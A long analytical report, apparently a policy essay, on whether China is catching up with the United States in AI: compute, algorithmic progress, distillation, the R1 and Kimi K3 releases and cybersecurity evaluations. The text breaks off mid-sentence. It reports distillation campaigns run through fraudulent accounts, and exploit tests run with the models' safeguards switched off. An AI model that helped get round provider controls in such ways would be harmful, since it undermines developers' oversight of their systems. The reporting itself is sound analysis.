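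A country's lead in compute can also be much larger than its lead in capability. If China has a seventh of America's compute, and American compute grows 2.5-fold a year, China has about as much as the United States had two years ago. Yet China's best models are only months behind. More efficient methods and distillation partly make up for having less compute. National compute is also a poor guide to the size of the best project, because most AI compute probably does not go to the leading developers, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* argues.

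At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, close to the central estimate for all of China. If Beijing had put most of the country's chips behind a single developer, that developer could have trained models on OpenAI's scale, but little would have been left for anyone else. A shortage of compute may therefore not stop China from matching the best American model, but it would make it much harder for China to run as many copies.

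## How fast methods and capabilities reach the rival

Chinese developers stay within months of the best American models with far less compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer that far behind in compute can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leader's, or training on the output of the leader's models, which is called distillation. Whether a lead lasts depends largely on how fast rivals can copy and distill.

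### The channels

| Channel | What travels | Delay | What slows it | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | Methods, sometimes data recipes | Months, for experiments and a new training run | Secrecy, missing details, scarce compute | Fewer or vaguer papers |
| Open weights | A finished model and its design, but not its training data | Hours | Closed release | Which models anyone can download |
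| Staff who move | Unwritten know-how, including what failed | Probably months | Pay, visas, contracts | Public career profiles |
| Distillation | Skills that show in a model's answers | Starts on release day, then weeks or months of training | Blocked accounts, hidden reasoning, unreleased models | Very little, since the developer holds the logs |
| Theft | Code, plans or a whole model | None for a finished model | Security | Often nothing until a prosecution |
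| Independent rediscovery | The knowledge that something is possible | Several months in the known cases | Scarce compute for experiments | Dates of the first and second working versions |

A published paper spares a rival from having to find a method, but the rival still has to put it to use. Epoch AI points out that even if a developer understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so what they learn from others has not replaced their own research. Papers also help the leader. DeepSeek published methods for handling long texts and for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that need less compute, and American developers could use both.

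Since the best American models are closed, open weights mostly spread capabilities among Chinese developers and from China to everyone else. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of the training data for its model Inkling.

The movement of staff has so far favoured the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. But researchers can spread ideas without changing jobs. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the American research institute Ai2, writes in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that people in Silicon Valley accept that staff go home and discuss their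 employers' latest technical secrets with friends.

Theft is the hardest channel to observe. In March 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres, beginning in May 2022. The case became public almost two years after the copying began, so having no known theft in 2026 is weak evidence that none has happened.

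Rediscovery can be quick even when the leader reveals little. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers, including DeepSeek, followed OpenAI's o1 within months, some using several times less compute.

### Copying a result and finding a new one

A follower knows the result is achievable, so it can commit compute with more confidence than the leader could. It can also compare its attempts with the leader's product and stop when they match. The leader also had to spend resources on ideas that failed. The follower loses its advantage once it catches up, because it then has to do the same. How fast a rival closes a gap is therefore a poor guide to how fast it would pull ahead.

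A shortage of compute may help a little with invention. Epoch AI notes that a developer short of compute has more reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while the leader loses more if a risky idea fails in a much larger training run. But OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced modern language models, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models. Epoch AI expects developers with more compute to keep finding new methods at least as fast as others.

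### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed result. If a result that took 90 units of training compute last year takes 30 this year, algorithmic progress is threefold a year. The term is slightly misleading because it usually includes gains from better training data.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of estimating the rate. The simpler way is to pick a level of capability, find the AI models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit a statistical model of how compute and time affect capability. Both lack data because developers rarely disclose their compute, and a line through a handful of AI models can give absurd rates of 30,000-fold a year. The statistical models often assume that all developers have equally good methods at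 any one time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could cut the growth rate in one well-known estimate by up to a factor of nine.

Ho and colleagues made that estimate in 2024 using 231 language models released from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *The Price of Progress* (2025) instead started from the falling price of running open models and removed the part due to cheaper hardware.

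Experiments avoid some of the problems of historical data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes one in which researchers trained small models with the public methods and data of different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. This rate of improvement was much lower than in most other studies, partly because the models were tiny and the experiment left out reasoning and other later stages of training.

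The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which tracked the models that reached each known level of capability with the least training compute from 2023 to 2025. How fast that compute requirement falls matters most to a follower. But a model that reaches an old level with little compute may have trained on the answers of the model that got there first, so the estimates probably include the effect of distillation as well as better algorithms.

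The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, before a rival with one fifth of the compute could achieve a fixed result.

| Source | Fall in compute per year | Time to reach the leader's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small-model experiments | 1.57-fold | 43 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 231 models | 2.7-fold | 20 months |
| *The Price of Progress*, prices of open models | 3-fold | 18 months |
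| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, benchmark scores | 4- to 8-fold | 9 to 14 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess including later training | 10-fold (likely range 2 to 50) | 8 months |
| MIRI, cheapest models at each level | 16- to 60-fold | 5 to 7 months |

### A rival with one fifth of the compute

Suppose the leader has five times as much compute as the rival, neither side adds any, and both get every new method at once. The compute needed for a given result falls threefold a year. The rival can match the leader's present model when the compute needed has fallen to a fifth, which happens after t years, where 3ᵗ = 5:

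t = ln 5 / ln 3 ≈ 1.46 years, or about 18 months

The leader also uses the new methods during those 18 months. The next table shows the size of each side's training runs, measured by the compute they would need with today's methods. The rival's present run is set to 1.

| Date | Rival | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 5 |
| After 18 months | 5 | 25 |
| After 35 months | 25 | 125 |

The rival reaches every level 18 months after the leader does. If new methods took six months to reach the rival, the lag would be 24 months, and the leader's effective advantage would be 8.7-fold instead of 5-fold.

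Real training runs also grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that compute for the largest ones grows about fivefold a year. If both sides kept up that pace, the lag would shrink to seven months, though the leader would still have five times as much compute. With a tenfold gap, the lag would be ten months, or about five if distillation made the rival's compute three times as effective. The measured Chinese lags, mostly between two and ten months, are therefore compatible with a large American advantage in compute that isn't shrinking.

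### Whether the largest gains need scale

The example assumes that a new method helps a small training run as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the changes gave modest savings in compute that did not depend on scale. The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to Transformers, which today's language models use. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

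Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to the training runs of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the gains they could reconstruct came from the switch to Transformers and a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of data. Both help large runs more, so the researchers conclude that developers with more compute have gained more from new algorithms.

In Epoch AI's reading of the same experiment, the Transformer's compute saving was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, so it grew about fourfold when compute grew thirtyfold. At that rate, a developer with five times its rival's compute would get roughly twice the saving. Once both had adopted Transformers, a fivefold advantage in compute would be equivalent to a tenfold advantage before, so the gap in ability would have widened even if both had learned of the method at the same time.

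But the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude, and the study covers only the period before reasoning models. Better data may also help small models more than large ones. Researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment suggest that careful filtering helps small models most, because large ones have room to learn from worse text. Epoch AI adds that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that need scale.

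Results from released models also favour the developer with more compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released up to March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best ones. But the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period, because of both shared and proprietary methods. In their data, following took much less compute than leading. They used a single knowledge test for the main result, and their compute figures leave out the reinforcement learning that now takes up much of training.

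In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a University of Chicago team found that developers needed a lot of compute even to discover and check the largest past advances. If that still holds, a rival with less compute is at a disadvantage in both finding and using the best methods. This is moderate evidence against the overtaking claim as long as China has much less compute.

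### Can distillation carry a rival past the leader?

Epoch AI estimates that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times as far across a broad range of tasks, and much further on a few narrow ones. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to transfer much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability into smaller models.

The distilled copies were worse than the original, and the smallest were much worse. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8. Distilled models can also do well on the tasks in their training data and badly on others.

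A model trained only on another model's answers has no obvious way to surpass its teacher across the board. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" (quoted in ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). That doesn't follow, because a developer that distils can also do its own research, use the compute it saves for reinforcement learning, and learn from several American models with different strengths. Distillation would then bring the developer close to those models, and further progress would depend on its own methods and compute. Lambert thinks distillation already matters less than it did, because so much of training now consists of the model learning from its own experience.

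### The accusations and the replies

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) is the most detailed public accusation of distillation by a company. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

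In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a still larger campaign, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' model development, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At the end of the month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

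In July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). In September, it called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment from the Associated Press, according to its report on the advisory, carried by ABC News.

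*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a reply to Kratsios from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. scaling01 dates Fable 5 to 9 June, which would have given Moonshot five weeks. Either interval is too short to train a large model from scratch, so Fable 5 cannot explain most of Kimi K3's ability. But Moonshot could have added Fable 5's answers late in training, or distilled earlier Claude models for months, as Anthropic says it did.

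The evidence that Chinese developers distilled American models is fairly strong. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and, for Moonshot, matches with the public profiles of senior staff. But outsiders cannot check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with these companies. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reports that an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, sometimes called itself Claude. This is weaker evidence, since a model could pick up the name from Claude's answers on public web pages.

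How much distillation contributed is far less certain. Anthropic supports export controls and argues that distillation makes the controls look less effective than they are, so it has an interest in a large estimate of distillation's contribution. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said that Kimi K3 owed a great deal to talent, infrastructure and resources. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls distillation helpful but "not a panacea", and predicts that restricting it will not decide the balance of capabilities.

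If American defences against distillation work, and Chinese models then fall further behind on private benchmarks while Chinese compute stays the same, distillation must have mattered a lot. The delay to Z.ai's next model is an early hint of this, since one source blamed it partly on such defences, but the new limits on overseas compute could also explain it.

### Signs that diffusion is slowing

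A fall in publishing by American developers would be the easiest sign to observe that methods are spreading more slowly, but it is weak evidence because others can work out unpublished methods, as the quick imitation of o1 shows. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes a recurring cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did. A new secret method will widen the gap for a while even if methods spread as fast as ever.

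Chinese developers may also close their models. Epoch AI saw Alibaba leaning toward closed models in early 2026, although Baidu had moved toward open ones after R1. Closing models would slow the exchange of ideas between Chinese laboratories, which Lambert considers one of China's main strengths, and would give American developers less to copy. It would not stop American methods and capabilities from reaching China.

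Tighter security matters if it changes what rivals obtain, which the number of banned accounts does not measure. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those Anthropic banned. Keeping the strongest models private would cut off distillation more reliably, but developers would lose the revenue from selling them. American developers may also gain from training on the tasks of real users, an advantage that rivals cannot get from a paper or download. Interconnects argues that this is the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate.

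The most direct measure of diffusion is the time a rival takes to replicate a new capability. For each major advance, an observer can record when the leader released it and when a rival first matched it on a private benchmark. If the first few took four months and later ones took nine or twelve, diffusion would be slowing. The average has to allow for advances that nobody has matched yet, because leaving them out makes diffusion look faster than it is. The cause of a delay also needs checking, because a rival that can't afford a training run would look much like one that hasn't learned the method. Interconnects expects some Chinese developers to run short of money, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later.

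## What DeepSeek's and Moonshot's releases showed

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, convinced many Americans that the United States was losing its lead in AI. Commentators judged both models within days, mostly from published scores and prices. Later tests show that the alarmed commentators made mistakes, as did some of the sceptics.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

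DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in late December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

According to the report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for sale in China. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $5.576 million, the number that made V3 famous. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so training took about 57 days.

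DeepSeek's reported figure leaves out salaries, earlier research, failed experiments and the price of the chips, though many people took it for the whole cost of creating a frontier model. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost $61 million. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* notes that the company itself warned that the figure excluded prior research. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis thought the figure was only a small part of the total, according to heise online's *DeepSeek*.

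The fair comparison is with another model's final training run. Willison noted that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, to train on about the same amount of text. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, also 11 times as many as V3. Training compute is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens, so V3's mixture-of-experts design can explain most of the saving. That design was already public, and American developers could use it too. The saving was real, but it did not make large amounts of compute unnecessary.

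V3 was also some way behind the best American models. SemiAnalysis later scored it just below GPT-4o, which was seven months old when V3 came out. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* rates V3 as only equal to Claude 3 Opus, which was then nearly ten months old.

### R1 and the market

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained V3's base model with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until the model learned to reason at length, as OpenAI's o1 did. DeepSeek then published the method and the weights.

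A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, a record at the time. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter kept growing about 2.5-fold a year, despite investors' fears that good models had become so cheap that developers would need far fewer chips. In July 2025, Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

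Others inferred that China had nearly caught up. R1 came out 130 days after OpenAI's o1-preview. Raschka and the 17-benchmark study *How far behind are open models* both give that interval as R1's lag, so their figures count as one piece of evidence.

R1 beat some of o1-preview's scores at that point, but it did not match OpenAI's reasoning models on every benchmark. On SemiAnalysis' set of reasoning-era benchmarks, it started 12.1 points behind. DeepSeek closed that gap with an update, R1-0528, in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview. By then, Google and OpenAI had advanced the frontier with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3.

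### What happened after R1

The 17-benchmark study found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and then grew, on both public and private benchmarks. The two sets have no benchmarks in common, so it is less likely that one odd test produced the result. If R1 had been a step towards overtaking, the next Chinese releases should have narrowed the gap further.

DeepSeek's models kept improving. CAISI tested three of DeepSeek's 2025 models alongside OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out in the same month as DeepSeek V3.1. The figures are the percentages of tasks each model solved.

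| Benchmark | R1 (January) | R1-0528 (May) | V3.1 (August) | GPT-5 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 58.3 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 91.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 25.4 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 63.0 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 16.7 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |

On general knowledge, even R1 was almost level with a model released seven months later. It was far behind on software and cybersecurity, where a model has to carry out a long series of actions. American developers were turning to this kind of work, so DeepSeek faced a new gap just as it was closing the old one. In September 2025 CAISI judged DeepSeek's models to be behind American ones in cost as well as performance, even though R1 had become famous for being cheap.

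However, yaroslavvb's count, which uses Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, shows the gap shrinking over almost the same period. Open models went from 9.8 months behind at V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months behind by mid-2026. The two estimates use different benchmarks and starting points. V3 and R1 came out less than four weeks apart, but measuring from V3 will show China catching up, while measuring from R1's four-month lag may show it falling behind.

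### The first week of Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Beijing start-up with about 300 employees, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune reported that the release surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 until early 2027. A week before the release, SemiAnalysis had described Chinese developers as "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

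The next day, Axios declared that America's commanding lead was gone. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race and used K3 to argue against regulating American developers. DW reported that financial markets were shaken again. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". According to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026), he wrote that the usual estimate of six to eight months had shrunk to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

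Fedasiuk's estimate of "weeks" fits the Intelligence Index, where K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. But before the end of the month, other writers had looked at a wider range of evidence and published better estimates, which were longer. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months. Thezvi's *On Kimi K3* put the model at least four months behind, and probably about six. scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months from Epoch AI's broader index.

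Moonshot's choice of benchmarks is a reason to treat its launch results for K3 with caution. The company published 35 results, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent tasks. None tested cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, serious mathematics or the handling of very long texts. Epoch AI then found that K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on the FrontierMath benchmark. A developer may leave out a test for innocent reasons, but the subjects Moonshot left out included two of K3's worst.

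K3's most quoted win was in a ranking for building web pages, where people compare two results and vote for one. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking. The Decoder gives it 1,679 points and Fable 5 1,631. The ranking covers a narrow skill, however, and K3's lead was small. On the usual rating scale, 48 points means that people would prefer K3's page about 57 percent of the time.

K3 was also not always cheaper to use than Opus 4.8. Axios reported that it cost 40 percent less, but Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) found that it cost more to run on the private office tasks where it came second, and that it took nearly an hour per task. A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens per task.

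### The joint cyber evaluation

On 23 July, a week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI published the results of two cybersecurity tests. In the first, ExploitBench, each model tries to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which gives an attacker control of the target. K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models averaged 20. A model with a 7 percent chance of success on each task would fail all 41 about one time in twenty, so K3's true success rate was probably below 7 percent, compared with almost 50 percent for the leading American models.

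The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best earlier open model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76% | 32% | 24% |
| Highest-severity exploits, of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average step reached, of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven.

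These differences are too large to be due to chance, and they are strong evidence that China had not caught up in this field. But the institutes called the evaluation preliminary, and they could not run their full set of tests because of how K3 was hosted. The first test covers only one piece of software. The network in the second test had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a way through. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards. Doing so makes sense for judging what each country's developers can do, but it overstates the difference between what a criminal could get from the public American models and from K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

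The tests also showed that a model's general scores can mislead about a particular ability. In May, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted this estimate with K3's release ten weeks later as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But the K3 scores that had impressed people were for other kinds of work. Its cyber results were compatible with Amodei's estimate, and in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the best open model on its cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

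The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain the uneven results. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained largely on Claude's public answers would have seen few examples of advanced hacking. Moonshot may also have put little effort into training K3 for it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The reassurance from the cyber tests did not last long. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more compute spent on post-training, the stage that follows the initial training on text. The company applied reinforcement learning to hundreds of kinds of task. It had therefore improved its model a great deal in three months without training a new base model.

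Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, collected the results of independent tests by Artificial Analysis, including these.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% | 70% |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, rating) | 1,534 | 1,846 | 1,866 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 47% | 52% | 61% |
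| CritPt (physics) | 23% | 25% | 32% |
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 | 58 |

The score rose from 13 to 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on practical command-line tasks. The gains on hard scientific questions were small. In Moonshot's own comparison, the new model scored 30 points below GPT-6 Astra on a scientific version of Terminal-Bench.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, which all scored 53. Willison called it the first time an open-weight model had scored so highly against the frontier. He ranked it second on the index and Franzen ranked it fourth, perhaps because they counted different models. K3, the earlier Kimi model, scored 57 in July but 44 in October because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. K3.1 Pro's 55 is therefore a large improvement over K3, even though it is lower than K3's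 July score.

Cybersecurity was among the areas that improved. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's offensive abilities. Even so, Artificial Analysis found that K3.1 Pro scored 64 percent on its Cyber Index, up from K3's 41 percent, and 95 percent on another security test, CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from 58 percent. The joint evaluation used different tests, and neither institute appears to have published results for K3.1 Pro by early December. Still, K3's 0 out of 41 is outdated as a measure of China's level in cybersecurity.

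K3.1 Pro did worse in real work than on benchmarks. Agent Arena ranks models using people's own sessions with AI agents, looking at whether users confirm that a task is finished, complain or have to correct the model. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Enthusiasm on social media is a worse guide, especially given the alleged paid-influencer scandal on X around the launch, which Franzen also mentions.

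American developers soon pulled ahead again. In October K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the best model on the Intelligence Index. By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The index may have changed again between those dates, but Raschka's figures, from a different index, also show Claude Fable 5.2 clearly ahead in December.

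### Were the alarmed readings right about the trend?

Fedasiuk and Axios were wrong about China's position in July, but they may have been right that it was catching up. By Raschka's count, the lag at release halved between R1 and K3.1 Pro. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute also saw open models' lag in cyber ability shrink during 2026.

The sceptics have also predicted badly. SemiAnalysis had thought Chinese developers had too little compute to reach the frontier, but in August K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own set of agent benchmarks, although its staff still preferred Fable for daily work. In July, scaling01 wrote that nobody would be talking about China catching up if Anthropic and OpenAI had already released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6. Both models were out by October, and K3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than either on the Intelligence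 Index.

The most striking evidence that open models are catching up faster comes from SemiAnalysis, which divides the history of language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. They took about 17 months in the first era, 8.5 in the reasoning era and 4.8 in the era of agents that began in late 2025. The last figure depends on counting from Claude Opus 4.5. Counting from GPT-5.2, which did better on the same tests, gives six months.

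American developers also sped up. SemiAnalysis found that the leading closed models came out every 213 days on average in the first era, 120 in the second and 51 in the third. Dividing each era's catch-up time by its release interval gives the number of new models the leaders released while open models were catching up, which was about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9. By that measure, open models have not narrowed the gap. The measure is rough, since each new release may now be a smaller step, but it supports thezvi's remark that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models while "the months are denser now".

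Chinese developers' lag in months has probably shrunk since late 2025, at least on public tests, but there is much less evidence that the gap in ability has shrunk. The alarmed readings were right that Chinese developers can follow quickly and that estimates of the lag go out of date within a few months.

### How far one release should move an estimate

K3 should have changed estimates of the lag much more than estimates of who will eventually lead, because a fast follower does not necessarily overtake the leader.

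For the lag, the size of the change should depend on how reliable the new reading is. A standard way to combine an old estimate with a new one is

new estimate = old estimate + w × (reading − old estimate), where w = s₀² / (s₀² + s₁²)

Here s₀ is the typical error of the old estimate and s₁ is that of the reading. Suppose an analyst in early July 2026 thought China was seven months behind, give or take two. K3 then scores about 1.5 months behind on the Intelligence Index. Readings of K3 from different sources ranged from 1.5 to about 6 months, so a single index could easily be wrong by three months. The weight w is 4/13, or 0.31, and the new estimate is 5.3 months. That is a substantial change for one model, but the estimated gap is still much longer than "a matter of weeks".

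The likelihood ratio is the right tool for judging whether China is about to overtake the United States. If a model close to the best American ones had a probability of 0.8 from a country about to take the lead and 0.5 from one that is only a fast follower, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, and someone who had given overtaking a 10 percent chance should raise that to 15 percent. Treating K3.1 Pro as a second, equally strong piece of evidence would raise it to 22 percent, but this overstates the evidence because the two models share a base. The Americans' return to a clear lead by December counts the other way. If that had a probability of 0.5 if China was about to overtake and 0.9 if it was not, it lowers the estimate to 14 percent. These probabilities are only illustrative, but with them, two widely publicised releases and one American response raise the estimate by only 4 percentage points.

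A better sign of overtaking would be a Chinese model that reached some level on several private benchmarks before any other model and that American developers took months to match. K3 came first in a few skills, such as building web pages, but whether Chinese models will overtake American ones overall is unsettled. Projections by scaling01 show that if the trends of July 2026 continue, Chinese models will pass American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch AI's index.

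### A checklist for the next release

1. Find out what the cost figure covers. A final training run should be compared only with another final training run.
2. Look for subjects missing from the developer's own benchmarks, especially hard mathematics and cybersecurity.
3. Wait for at least one private test and one index with a different mix of tasks. For K3 this took about a week.
4. For any particular danger, use a test of that ability, and check which model it covers and whether its safeguards were on.
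5. Compare the cost and time per finished task, not the price per token.
6. Check whether an index has changed its tests before comparing scores from different months.
7. Ask whether the model did anything first, or only matched what an American model had already done.
8. Look again after the leaders' next two or three releases. At the recent pace, that means three to five months.

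## Whether AI-assisted research makes the lead grow

Chinese developers stayed within months of the best public American models in 2026. That does not refute the runaway claim, which is about what happens once AI does most of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system, given enough compute, designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

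AI can speed up research well before that point. A model writes and runs the code for an experiment, then suggests what to try next. Researchers then test more ideas, find better training methods sooner and build a better model, which speeds up the next round of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

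Any developer with a good enough model gets some of this benefit. A national lead grows only if the gains stay inside the leading country, the leader has enough compute to test the extra ideas, and the rival does not speed up as much.

### A constant lag and a growing gap

Suppose a leader and its rival each make one unit of progress a month, with the rival 7 months behind, and then the leader's speed doubles. For the next 7 months the leader gains 2 units a month and the rival gains 1, so the gap in capability grows from 7 units to 14. If the rival then doubles its speed too, the gap stays at 14 units and the lag is still 7 months.

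If the rival never speeds up, the gap keeps growing by a unit a month. After t months the rival is at level t − 7, counting from the leader's level when it sped up. Once t is more than 7, the leader passed that level at month (t − 7)/2, so

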